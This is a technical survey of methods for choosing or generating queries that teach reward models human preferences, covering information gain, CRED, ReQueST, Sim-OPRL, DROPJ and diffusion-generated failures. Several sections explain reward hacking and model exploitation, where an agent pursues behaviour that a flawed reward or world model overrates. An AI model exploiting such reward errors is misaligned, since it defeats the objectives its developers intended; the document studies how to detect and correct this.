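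*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction for a learner that asks an expert for demonstrations. It notes that information gain about the reward may favour precise estimates for states that the learner already knows to avoid. Those queries are unnecessary for learning a good policy, but they may be worthwhile for understanding someone's preferences.

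They may also be worthwhile if the agent will later work in a different environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who writes a reward function for a flight-booking assistant. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In the training environment, penalties for price and layovers are enough to make the assistant pick the best flight, a $7 nonstop, so Alice doesn't notice that she forgot about overnight flights. The assistant later books a bad one.

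The method would ask Alice to choose between two reward functions that ignore layovers. One leads the assistant to an overnight flight for $6, and the other to a daytime flight for $8. Neither is the best flight available, so her answer would not change the assistant's choice in training, but it would reveal the preference that matters later. In simulations with 20 questions, selecting the reward functions by information gain led to much lower regret in new environments than selecting them at random.

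Whether an uncertainty is worth resolving depends on which decisions the agent will face. IDRL aims for a good policy in a single environment, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the best way to learn a reward that carries over to other environments. They suggest looking for good policies across a distribution of environments, but developers would then have to specify that distribution.

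Mindermann and colleagues also found that low uncertainty can be misleading. They gave the simulated user a reward with interactions between features, but used a reward model in which features only add up. The method's uncertainty fell nearly to zero, yet regret in new environments stayed high.

### When the starting belief is wrong

Information-gain scores depend on the current belief, so when that belief is confident but wrong, the question that would correct it can score low. If earlier data have raised the probability of the progress-only objective to 99%, comparing A with B scores only 0.01 bits, even if people do care about close passes.

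*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies this problem in robots that first learn from human demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but ignore its distance from people. A standard method would treat that distance as evidence of what the person wants, then use its first questions to correct the error.

Their remedy sorts the task's features into three groups before the robot asks any questions. An earlier method detects which features the demonstrator neglected, and a language model identifies the irrelevant ones. The robot keeps its belief about the features that the person demonstrated well, discards its belief about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Ordinary information gain then favours questions about the neglected features, because the robot is most uncertain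 about those. Across 20 simulated set-ups, the robot's highest-ranked trajectories had 13.0% higher reward than with the standard method after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten.

The robot can also tell people which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on it. In a study with 12 participants, both the corrected belief and these explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each worked better with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct grouping of features in this study. In simulation, errors in the grouping made the robot less accurate until later answers replaced the good evidence it had discarded. Focusing people on one neglected feature also eventually stopped helping, because their answers no longer showed how to weigh it against the others.

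Participants saw every trajectory in simulation because running arbitrary trajectories on a real robot would have been unsafe, and a safety filter would have removed the bad behaviour from the comparisons. Merker and colleagues cite evidence that reward models calibrated on such filtered data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

### Disagreement as a cheap substitute

Computing information gain requires a set of plausible objectives, which is hard to obtain for a neural network. Many researchers have instead trained a small ensemble and asked about the pairs on which its members disagreed. Some call this uncertainty sampling, though it differs from choosing the question whose answer is hardest to predict.

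*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) measures disagreement by counting each model's prediction as a vote. If a fraction p of the models predicts that people will prefer the first trajectory, disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest when the vote is evenly split. This measure ignores how strongly the models disagree. If half the models put the chance at 49% and half at 51%, disagreement is at its maximum, but the answer gives only about 0.0003 bits of information about which half is right. The paper therefore also tests information gain, estimated from the ensemble's probabilities.

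Early results from selecting questions by disagreement were mixed. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three to select questions for robotics tasks and Atari games, and reported that on some tasks this led to worse performance than choosing questions at random. They called their measure a crude approximation and said it would be better to select questions by their value of information, which they left to future work.

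Later studies on simulated control found something similar. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing questions by disagreement helped on some robot-arm tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. *LEMUR* (2026) compared random questions with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Choosing the uncertain pairs helped only modestly, and the amount of behaviour shown in each question mattered much more. Christiano and colleagues had also found that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips.

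A better score might not have helped much in these experiments, because a selection rule can only rank the candidates it receives.

### CRED: searching for the environment as well as the trajectory

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates candidates to separate the objectives that remain plausible. It uses counterfactual reasoning to work out how an agent would behave if a particular objective were the true one, and environment design to change the surroundings until different objectives lead to different behaviour.

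On an empty street, a cautious car and a progress-only car would drive the same way, so comparing their trips would yield 0 bits. If a pedestrian stood beside the short route, the progress-only car would still take it (trip A) while the cautious car would detour (trip B), and the answer would yield 0.30 bits. A street with two pedestrians on a much faster route could produce trips C and B, and comparing those could yield 0.72 bits.

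CRED assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It chooses each question as follows.

1. Propose an environment, such as a street layout or an arrangement of objects on a table.
2. Draw many sets of weights from the current belief and keep a smaller number that differ as much as possible in direction.
3. For each set of weights, find the best trajectory in that environment, with reinforcement learning or another optimiser.
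4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keep the best pair.
5. Use the result to propose a more promising environment, and repeat from step 2 until the search budget runs out.
6. Show the person the best pair from the whole search and update the belief with the answer.

Step 5 uses Bayesian optimisation, a technique for searching when each trial is expensive. It fits a statistical model (a Gaussian process) that estimates the information gain of untried environments and the uncertainty of each estimate. The next environment is the one with the highest value of

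estimated information gain + κ × uncertainty of the estimate

A larger κ makes the search try more unfamiliar environments, whose usefulness is less certain. This uncertainty is separate from the uncertainty about what the person wants.

### Results in simulation

Tung and colleagues tested CRED in three simulated domains, each with ten simulated users whose preferences differed widely.

| Domain | What the user may care about | What CRED can change |
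|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game | direction of approach and landing speed | strength of the wind |
| Tabletop, a robot arm carrying coffee | which objects the arm passes over, and the length of its path | positions of the objects |
| Navigation, a delivery robot on a street network | length of the route and the surfaces it crosses | surface of each street on the shortest route |

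Accuracy here is the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. CRED's final accuracy was 0.998 in Lunar Lander, 0.979 in Tabletop and 0.906 in Navigation. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions in Lunar Lander and within 10 in Tabletop. In Navigation, where the robot had to learn about several surfaces, accuracy took around 16 questions to converge.

CRED outperformed two baselines in all three domains. The first baseline chose the most informative pair from a fixed set of random trajectories. The second, following Christiano and colleagues, trained a policy on the average of the current belief and added some random actions. This policy levelled off at about 0.6 and stopped producing informative questions after about eight.

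The researchers tested CRED's parts by removing them one at a time. Counterfactual reasoning in a fixed environment and environment design with the average-belief policy each learned more slowly or less accurately than CRED in every domain. CRED also beat versions that replaced its search over environments with the same number of randomly chosen ones, except in Navigation, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive. These random trajectories did not have to reach the destination, so they covered a wider range of features than sensible trips would.

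The remaining errors can still be harmful when the correlation over a grid of feature values is high, because the grid gives no extra weight to the choices an agent will face. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) tests an earlier version of the method more directly. It trains policies on the learned rewards and measures how much true reward they lose in new environments. On grid maps with different terrains, the average loss was 0.7% for CRED and 4.4% for random trajectories in a fixed environment. On street maps, the losses were 0.01% and 0.33%, so random trajectories were nearly as good.

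On the street maps, adding environment design to the average-belief policy raised the loss from 0.62% to 3.49%. Counterfactual reasoning by itself lost 1.72%, and both losses were larger than with random trajectories. Each component did badly there without the other, so developers cannot assume that a more elaborate environment search will improve their existing method.

### Results with people

Tung and colleagues then asked 25 people to answer six questions per task with CRED and with two alternatives, the average-belief policy and random trajectories in random environments. They told participants what to prefer so that they would have a true reward for comparison. The coffee-carrying arm was supposed to avoid electronics, and the delivery robot was supposed to avoid asphalt roads.

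| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Average-belief policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, Tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true reward, Navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of comparison (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

In Tabletop, the correlations for CRED and the random method did not differ by a statistically significant amount. A few participants had very different results from the rest, perhaps because they had not followed the instructions. In Navigation, CRED was significantly more accurate than the random method, although the random method had performed about as well in simulation.

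The likely reason is that a simulated user calculates the reward of any trajectory exactly, while a person has to understand a route that wanders and never reaches its destination. Every trajectory in a CRED question is the best one for some plausible objective, which gives it a recognisable purpose. Simulated labels can therefore make random queries look more useful than they would be with people. However, the study tested whether CRED could recover an objective that people had just read in their instructions, not their own preferences, which may be less clear or consistent.

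### Linear rewards and computing cost

CRED can learn only about features its designers have listed, and it assumes that each one adds to the reward independently. If people accept grass on dry days but not in the rain, a single weight for grass cannot represent their preference, and CRED would still settle on a wrong weight with high confidence after searching many imagined streets. Mindermann and colleagues observed this failure when their method wrongly assumed a linear reward. CRED also assumes that people apply the same reward in the imagined environments as in the real one.

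A neural network could represent such interactions, but the calculation would then need plausible networks instead of plausible weights. Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF can supply such networks and uses the same information-gain score.

The other main limitation is the amount of computation required, since CRED runs one search inside another. If it tried 20 environments and optimised 10 trajectories in each, choosing a single question would take 200 optimisation runs. Tung and colleagues suggest evaluating environments in parallel and using faster approximations of information gain. The earlier version proposes training one policy that adapts quickly to different weights. Either would help most where optimising a trajectory takes a full run of reinforcement learning, as in Lunar Lander, and less on a small street map, where finding the best route takes little computation.

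## Generating trajectories with a learned model of the environment

CRED uses hand-written simulators to search for its questions. Many tasks have no such simulator, but developers may have recordings of a machine acting. They can use the recordings to train a world model, a model that predicts what follows from each action, and then generate new trajectories with it. The recordings don't need labels for how good each outcome is, because the world model only learns to predict outcomes.

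The founding method of this kind is ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which Reddy and colleagues released in 2019.

### How ReQueST builds a query

The procedure has six steps.

1. Record an agent acting at random in the training environment, and train a world model on the recordings.
2. Train an ensemble of reward models on a few imperfect demonstrations that the user has labelled.
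3. Use the world model to construct four trajectories, each of which maximises a different acquisition function.
4. Ask the user to label every step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
5. Retrain the ensemble on all the labels so far and go back to step 3, until the user is satisfied with the result.
6. Deploy an agent that plans with the world model. It searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, takes the first action and plans again.

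The world model gives every trajectory τ a likelihood:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here s₀ is the starting state, and each further factor is the probability of the next state given the current state and action. The formula has no factor for how likely the actions are. A trajectory in which a delivery car jumps from one street to another gets a very low likelihood, but one in which the car swerves towards a crowd does not, as long as the model predicts that the swerve leads there. ReQueST can therefore generate terrible driving that is still physically plausible under the model.

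To make a query, ReQueST looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is the acquisition function, and λ sets how much realism counts. The search starts from a rough trajectory, calculates how small changes would affect the total, and adjusts the trajectory to raise it. Changing individual pixels in an image would mostly produce visual noise, so Reddy and colleagues train an encoder that compresses each image into a short list of numbers (32 for a driving game) and a decoder that turns the list back into an image. The search changes only these lists and the actions.

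Suppose the search produces two candidate trips for the delivery car. In one, a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the car passes close by, which gives an acquisition score of 0.5 and a log-likelihood of −40. In the other, a pedestrian walks out through the side of a parked van, which gives a score of 0.9 and a log-likelihood of −100. With λ = 0.001, the totals are 0.46 and 0.80, so the user sees the impossible trip. Raising λ to 0.01 changes the totals to 0.10 and −0.10, so the user sees the possible trip instead.

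At λ = 0, only the decoder keeps the trajectory realistic. At the opposite extreme, which Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, the search chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the world model fills in every later state.

### Four acquisition functions

Each acquisition function aims at a different fault in the reward model.

| Target | Formula | Fault it is meant to find |
|---|---|---|
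| Uncertainty | J_u(τ) = average over steps of (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) | Behaviour that the labels so far leave open |
| High reward | J₊(τ) = sum over steps of the predicted reward | Reward hacking, where bad behaviour has a high predicted reward |
| Low reward | J₋(τ) = −J₊(τ) | Too few unsafe examples, or a wrong idea of what is unsafe |
| Novelty | J_n(τ) = average of d(τ, τ′) over the labelled trajectories τ′ | Gaps in the data that the ensemble does not register as uncertain |

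In the uncertainty formula, m is the number of reward models, pᵢ is the set of class probabilities from model i, and p̄ is their average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Reddy and colleagues call this uncertainty sampling, but the average divergence equals the entropy of p̄ minus the average entropy of the pᵢ. This is the information-gain formula with reward models in place of candidate objectives, so a step scores 0 when all the models give it the same probabilities, however ambiguous the step is.

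High-reward queries show the user the behaviour that the current reward model rates highest. If the user labels any part of it as something other than good, the label corrects a mistake in the reward model that an agent would otherwise have exploited.

Low-reward queries have a weaker justification. Reddy and colleagues include them because they helped in practice, and do not regard them as a proxy for the value of information. Unsafe states are rare in ordinary data, and classifiers tend to perform poorly on classes with few examples.

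The novelty score measures distance between the encoded states f(s):

d(τ, τ′) = −(average over pairs of states of exp(−‖f(s) − f(s′)‖))

A pair of identical states contributes −1 to the score, a pair at distance 1 contributes −0.37, and a pair at distance 3 contributes −0.05. Moving away from the existing data therefore raises the score a lot at first, but moving further adds almost nothing. Novelty is most useful early in training, before ensemble disagreement is very informative.

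The model learns from the user's labels which class a step belongs to, but the developers set the reward for each class. In the navigation task below, the penalty for an unsafe step is ten times the reward for a good one. In the driving game, it is a tenth as large, which Reddy and colleagues chose so that the car would not drive too cautiously. ReQueST can remove uncertainty about which steps are unsafe, but not about how much safety to give up for progress.

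### Three tests with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three domains with programs in place of users, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

| | Handwritten digits | 2D navigation | Car Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Name the digit in an image | Reach a goal and avoid a trap | Cover new road and stay off the grass |
| Training conditions | Digits 5 to 9 | Start in the lower left, near the goal | Ordinary starts |
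| Test conditions | Digits 0 to 4 | Start in the upper right, near the trap | Same as in training |
| Source of queries | Image generator trained on all ten digits | Any position on the map | World model trained on random driving |
| Length of a query | One image | One step | 50 steps |

"Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior" compared ReQueST with two baselines in which people gave feedback only on real behaviour in the training environment. In one, they evaluated an agent that pursued the current learned reward, much as in Christiano and colleagues' work. In the other, they evaluated random actions. For digits, the baseline took images from the training set.

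ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines. In navigation, its reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models never learned to recognise the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The ReQueST agent did not always reach the goal, however. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) plots its success rate moving between about 60% and 80%, while the baselines stayed at zero. In Car Racing, ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700, and neither baseline reached 1,000.

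The navigation runs also show how high-reward queries expose reward hacking. The demonstrations moved up and to the right from the starting corner, with neutral steps on the way and good ones at the goal. The reward model extrapolated that going past the goal would be even better, so ReQueST's first high-reward queries landed in the far upper-right corner. The simulated user labeled them neutral, and later queries clustered inside the goal. The baselines kept this error because their agents never went far enough to receive a correcting label.

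Two of these wins follow from gaps that Reddy and colleagues deliberately built into the tests. Labels for the digits 5 to 9 cannot teach a classifier to label a 2, and an agent that starts beside the goal gains nothing by crossing the map to the trap. The navigation task also did not test a learned world model, because the researchers wrote the dynamics by hand and set λ to 0. Each query was a single jump from the starting corner to any position on the map, although the agent could move only 0.01 units per step on a map one unit wide. The navigation result shows that labels on out-of-reach states can make an agent safer. Car Racing is the stronger test of the full method, since the world model was learned from data and the test conditions gave ReQueST no built-in advantage.

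Whether ReQueST can learn about dangerous situations without entering them also depends on how developers collect the recordings used to train its world model. A car that drives at random may well hit something. Reddy and colleagues argue that developers would take this risk only once, because one world model can serve many tasks. They also suggest training the model on safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead.

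### Realistic or informative

The best value of λ differed by domain. With digits, an intermediate value worked best, so some loss of realism improved the classifier. In navigation, λ = 0 was essential, but Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes there, and λ = ∞ had to fail because a single realistic step could never reach the trap. In Car Racing, λ = ∞ did best.

Reddy and colleagues explain the pattern by how much the test conditions differ from training. If the agent will face situations missing from the data, the queries have to go beyond the data too. If it will face the same situations, unrealistic queries help little and are harder for a user to judge. A developer who doesn't know where an agent will work can't use this rule to set λ, and Reddy and colleagues chose their own values with the test results available.

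A likelihood penalty may not be enough to keep queries intelligible. In the driving game, the original search produced incomprehensible clips even when λ was high. Reddy and colleagues therefore started every query from a real frame and let the search adjust only the weights of five possible outcomes that the world model proposed, rather than set each next state freely.

The final clips at λ = ∞ made sense to a viewer. High-reward queries showed the car following the road round a bend, and low-reward queries showed it leaving the road as fast as possible. Uncertain queries showed it driving to the edge of the road, the boundary that the reward model most needs to learn, and slowing down. Novelty queries showed a stationary car, because most of the labelled data showed it moving. At λ = 0, the novelty search instead produced trajectories into the white void beyond the edge of the map, which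 was new but not useful for learning to drive.

### Separating the generator from the targeting

Unlike the baselines, ReQueST can generate states that the agent would not reach, and it searches among them for useful ones. To separate the effects of generating and searching, Reddy and colleagues added a baseline that used the same generator but sampled digit images, map positions and drives inside the world model at random.

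ReQueST clearly outperformed this baseline in Car Racing, but with digits and navigation it mainly learned faster. In navigation, the generator alone would have revealed the trap, because uniformly random positions hit it sooner or later, so the acquisition functions mostly reduced the number of labels required. Targeted sampling is much more valuable in Car Racing because random sampling quickly covers a small two-dimensional map but not the space of 50-step drives.

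The researchers also removed the acquisition functions one at a time.

- **Digits:** Removing uncertainty queries hurt. Removing novelty queries hurt at first but helped later on, because they kept producing grainy images of the same few digits.
- **Navigation:** Only the removal of uncertainty queries hurt. These queries had clustered along the borders of the goal and the trap.
- **Car Racing:** Removing low-reward queries hurt most.

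The acquisition function with the least theoretical support was thus the most useful in the hardest domain. Reddy and colleagues suggest that uncertainty queries help when the ensemble can estimate uncertainty accurately, as it could for digits and map positions. For images of a race track, knowing that unsafe examples were scarce was a better guide to choosing queries than the ensemble's disagreement. A fixed mixture of acquisition functions is a reasonable hedge, since nobody can tell in advance which will work.

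### When training and test conditions match

In an appendix, Reddy and colleagues repeated the digit and navigation comparisons without the change in conditions. They tested the classifier on the digits 5 to 9 and started the agent in its usual corner. ReQueST did about as well as the baselines or worse.

This follows from how each method uses its labels. Suppose the delivery car will work only on the streets where it trained, and its developers can collect 200 labels. If they label real trips, all 200 labels cover situations that the car will meet again. If they label generated trips instead, and half of those show crowded squares that the car will never enter, only 100 labels are relevant. The other 100 may make the reward model more accurate overall without changing how the car drives.

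Car Racing seems to contradict this, because ReQueST beat the baselines there without any change in conditions. Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to the baselines' data, which were repetitive and contained few unsafe states. The shortage of unsafe states probably mattered more because of how the agent plans. At every step it compares imagined futures, including some in which the car leaves the road, and it needs correct rewards for those to reject them. Ordinary data therefore need to cover every situation the agent will evaluate, which can include many that it will rarely or never enter.

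### Questions from competing policies

Later researchers kept the learned simulator but replaced the search. With *MoP-RL*, the method in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), users compare two generated trajectories instead of labelling every step. The paper leaves a study with human users to future work.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, generate only trajectories that could turn out to be optimal. They had settings such as intensive care in mind, where an algorithm has access to past records but cannot experiment on patients. Their method, Sim-OPRL, trains several dynamics models on the records and several reward models on the answers so far. For each reward model, it trains a policy inside the learned dynamics to maximise

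predicted reward − λ_T × (disagreement among the dynamics models)

It then runs these policies in the simulator and asks for a comparison of the two trajectories that the reward models disagree on most. The search pursues whatever might be good while avoiding places where the simulator may be wrong, so it is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about dynamics. Its penalty is based on disagreement among several world models trained on different samples of the records, whereas ReQueST's is based on likelihood under a single model. A single model can assign a high likelihood to an outcome it has no evidence for, but several models are likely to disagree about that outcome.

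Pace and colleagues counted how many comparisons each method needed to get within 20 points of the best possible return on a 100-point scale. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed about 225, while choosing the most uncertain pairs from the recorded trajectories took about 642. Sim-OPRL also needed fewer in the other four environments: 4 against 30, 49 against 66, 41 against 53, and 50 against 71. A method that could try its policies in the real environment needed only 75 comparisons for sepsis, so errors in the learned simulator still added considerably to the number of comparisons Sim-OPRL needed.

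Their theory relates that price to the quality of the simulator. Let ε be the acceptable loss in performance and ε_T the loss that would remain because of the simulator even if the reward were known exactly. The number of comparisons needed then grows in proportion to

1 / (ε − ε_T)²

If the target is 20 points, the denominator is 100 when the simulator accounts for 10 of them and 25 when it accounts for 15, so the method needs four times as many answers in the second case. Under the formula, no finite number of answers is enough once the simulator's share reaches 20. When Pace and colleagues removed the pessimism about dynamics in a small test environment, performance fell, partly because the method asked about regions where its predictions were unreliable anyway.

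The records also limit the queries Sim-OPRL can generate. Because it avoids poorly understood regions, it will rarely generate the unprecedented accidents that ReQueST's low-reward search is meant to find. This suits its purpose of finding the best policy the records can support, but it leaves the reward model untested on behaviour outside the records.

### A person at the controls

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, a method in which a person, rather than an automatic search, generates the trajectories. The person drives inside the world model with the arrow keys and deliberately makes some mistakes. The system cuts the drives into short clips, and the person compares random pairs of them.

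Kazantzidis and colleagues tested this idea against ReQueST in Car Racing, with human labels for both. Human labels matter here because the game's own reward function cannot score a generated image. The simulated user in the original experiment was a model trained on many recorded drives, and it could have been wrong about strange frames. To isolate the effect of human driving, they first used a version of their method with the same good, unsafe and neutral labels as ReQueST.

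ReQueST took 3 minutes and 13 seconds to generate one clip of 50 steps. Its best model, judged on both return and safety, needed 75 clips, so the user would have waited about four hours for them. Making clips by having a human drive in the simulator took five minutes in total. On one measure of variety, the human clips scored 25.6 and ReQueST's scored 14.4. The human clips also led to higher returns at every number of labels, though the difference between the best models was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Those two models spent about equally long on the grass. The evidence that human clips save time is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improve driving.

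ReQueST covered a few kinds of state that the person never visited. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these states are probably rare and need not be a priority for the agent, but a learned objective tends to be least reliable in rare situations. A person can deliberately drive onto the grass because they already know that grass is bad, but they can't deliberately seek out a fault in the reward model that nobody suspects. The researchers propose training on human drives first, then filling the gaps with a few rounds of automatic search, which would address this problem.

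The full version of DROPJ also records why the person prefers a clip. If one clip is unsafe and the other safe, the training target for the safe clip is a 100% chance of being preferred. If both are safe, the target for the better one is only 75%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 75% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1, but no finite gap gives 100%, so training keeps widening it. Safety therefore outweighs speed in the learned reward. With 500 comparisons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain preferences, but it covered less road than with the better of two plain-preference versions because it slowed down for bends.

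When two people reviewed the same 600 pairs of clips, both skipped 172, some because the world model had produced impossible images and others because the choice was ambiguous. Where both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of pairs that included an unsafe clip and 23% of the rest. One person supplied most of the labels in the study, so it provides little evidence about how well other drivers would find useful mistakes.

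### Diffusion and video models

The world models in these experiments were small and produced low-resolution images of a simple game. Since then, diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or video step by step, have made generated scenes far more realistic. Few researchers appear to have used them to choose questions for training a reward model, and most related work covers only part of ReQueST's loop.

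*Gen-Drive* (2024) is fairly close to the subject of this report, but it doesn't use its reward model's uncertainty to generate trajectories. A diffusion model generates 32 plans for a car in a traffic scene, along with the reactions of other road users. The plans are diverse because they are based on 32 typical destinations. A pipeline then compares pairs of plans, checking for collisions and for leaving the road, and the resulting preferences train the reward model. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, does much of the labelling.

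Robotics researchers have begun to generate failures, which recorded demonstrations rarely contain. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) takes the robot's movements from a recorded failure, transplants them into a recording of a success, and has a video world model predict what would happen. In one example, a robot that had held on to a reel of components now drops it on the table. A labelling system based on vision-language models, with human review, marks what the video shows, because the transplanted movement doesn't always cause the intended failure. In 6 of the 75 clips used, something else went wrong.

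Adding those 75 clips to 66 real recordings helped a failure detector find 33 of 36 real failures, up from 28, and reduced the number of successful runs with false alarms from 5 of 41 to none. The detector's job is similar to a cost model's. But the method generates more examples of the kinds of failure that have already happened, and does not search for failures the detector would miss.

Failures generated without a video model can also improve rewards for physical robots. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compares four sources of failures for adapting an existing reward model: a person guiding the robot's arm, the robot's own attempts, videos of human hands, and scripted errors in a simulated copy of the scene. Across three tasks, a real robot succeeded in an average of 40% of trials when trained with the original reward model, and 60% to 73% when trained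 with the adapted ones. Guiding the arm by hand gave the highest average, but the simulated failures were competitive, and the simulator labelled them automatically.

The cup-stacking task showed why the missing failures mattered. The original reward model scored the task as about half complete before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training on that reward cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. But the study compared sources of failures and did not test whether targeting particular failures would have worked better than scripting them in advance.

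Other projects include the missing search but use it for other purposes. *StressDream* (2026) uses it to evaluate and improve robot policies against a known notion of failure. It steers a video world model towards failures by adjusting the noise from which a diffusion model generates the next image. Its objective combines a failure score with a plausibility term, much like J(τ) + λ log p(τ). In a test with a simple simulated car whose true dynamics were known, the full method reliably found failures only where they could really occur. Replacing the failure score with disagreement among reward models would turn StressDream into a video version of ReQueST, but its published tests do not include this.

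Several methods are also described in terms of generated trajectories and human preferences but learn something other than the task's reward. *DreamTrue* (2026) collects human judgements of visible defects in generated robot videos. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses comparisons of imagined trajectories to correct the world model itself. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model as the reward model, not to generate the questions.

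Constructing questions from scratch has worked well when the search space is small. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) learns the settings of a controller that keeps a wheeled robot on a path. Informative questions constructed from the full continuous range of settings did at least as well in every experiment as the best questions from a sampled set, and better than random ones. Constructing them also avoided scoring many candidates. Generating a video takes far more computation than choosing a few controller settings, and a gradient search like ReQueST's has to generate and revise each clip many times before anyone sees it.

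## When generated behaviour is unrealistic

A label on a generated trajectory is useful only if the labeller can tell what happens in it and the same thing could happen in reality. An early attempt at query synthesis with human labellers produced images that people could not read. Modern generators make clips that are easy to follow but sometimes show impossible events, and an honest label for such an event can teach a reward model something false.

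### Questions that people cannot answer

Constructing queries can be much faster than picking them from a pool. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, give the example of a learner that must find the straight line separating two classes of points on a plane. The learner's error falls polynomially with the number of labels if it can only pick points from a pool, but can fall exponentially if it can construct them. For instance, it could take one point from each class, ask for the midpoint's label and keep halving the gap. Twenty answers would locate the boundary to within a millionth of the original distance, but nearly all the questions would be about points very close to the boundary.

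A mathematical function has a definite answer even for an unrealistic input. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units Using Examples and Queries*, used queries to learn to tell, with 99.7% accuracy, whether a string of 200 binary digits contains an odd number of ones. In 1992 they tried to teach a neural network to recognise handwritten digits in the same way, with people answering the queries. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical query showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People answered so inconsistently that the attempt failed.

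Angluin and colleagues proposed letting the labeller answer "I don't know", and allowed the final classifier to give those examples either label. They showed that if a class of concepts can be learned efficiently despite wrong answers, it can also be learned efficiently despite "I don't know" answers. For one class of concepts, learning with wrong answers takes vastly more queries than learning with "I don't know" answers. These results assume that the learner can also get reliable counterexamples to its current rule, but they support giving labellers a skip button instead of forcing them to guess.

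Skipped examples need more care when the learner is a reward model. A classifier that labels a meaningless blur as a 5 does little harm. But an agent searches for the behaviour with the highest reward, so if the reward model gives a skipped behaviour a high reward, the agent will pursue something that nobody was able to judge.

Diffusion models have since made images near the boundary much easier to read. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating*, steered one towards digits that were ambiguous to a classifier, or that two classifiers confidently labelled differently. The diffusion model kept the images close to real handwriting. The final dataset contains 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers named one of the two digits the researchers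 had targeted.

People still disagreed about many of these images, but some of the disagreement was predictable. The rank correlation between one classifier's uncertainty and the spread of people's answers was only 0.08 at first, but rose to 0.74 after the classifier was trained on those answers. Tuning the classifiers to individual participants improved the predictions for 241 of the 246, so part of the disagreement reflected stable differences between people. Better generators can therefore make queries legible without settling whose answer the model should learn.

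Trajectories can be harder to make legible than digits. ReQueST's original search produced incomprehensible driving clips even when λ gave realism a heavy weight.

### Clear but impossible

Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who developed RENEW, describe a maze in which two imagined runs have the same start and goal. One run follows the corridors and takes seven steps, while the other passes through a wall and takes three. A person asked which run is better may choose the three-step run because it reaches the goal sooner. The reward model then learns to favour that run, and an agent that plans with the same world model will head for the wall and get stuck there in the real maze.

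A similar mistake could make the delivery car dangerous. Suppose its world model was trained on few close passes, and the pedestrian vanishes from the generated video just as the car arrives. The labeller sees a fast trip in which nobody gets hurt and marks it as safe. Although the label is correct for the clip, the reward model learns from it that driving this way near real pedestrians is safe.

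Impossible examples can still help to learn the reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes each imagined trajectory by a short list of features, with values drawn at random from their feasible ranges. The labeller compares pairs that differ in at most two features, such as a 12-minute trip with one close pass and a 15-minute trip with none. Many of the combinations may be physically implausible, but the answers still show how people weigh the features against each other. By contrast, the impossible event in the vanishing-pedestrian clip hides what the labeller needs to judge.

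### Model exploitation

The maze agent shows model exploitation, in which an agent scores highly in the world model by relying on an event that could not happen in reality. Reward hacking can look the same from outside, since the agent also expects a high reward and behaves badly, but there the events are possible and the reward is wrong. Because the reward may be right in model exploitation, better labels on the quality of each run would not correct how the world model represents the maze wall.

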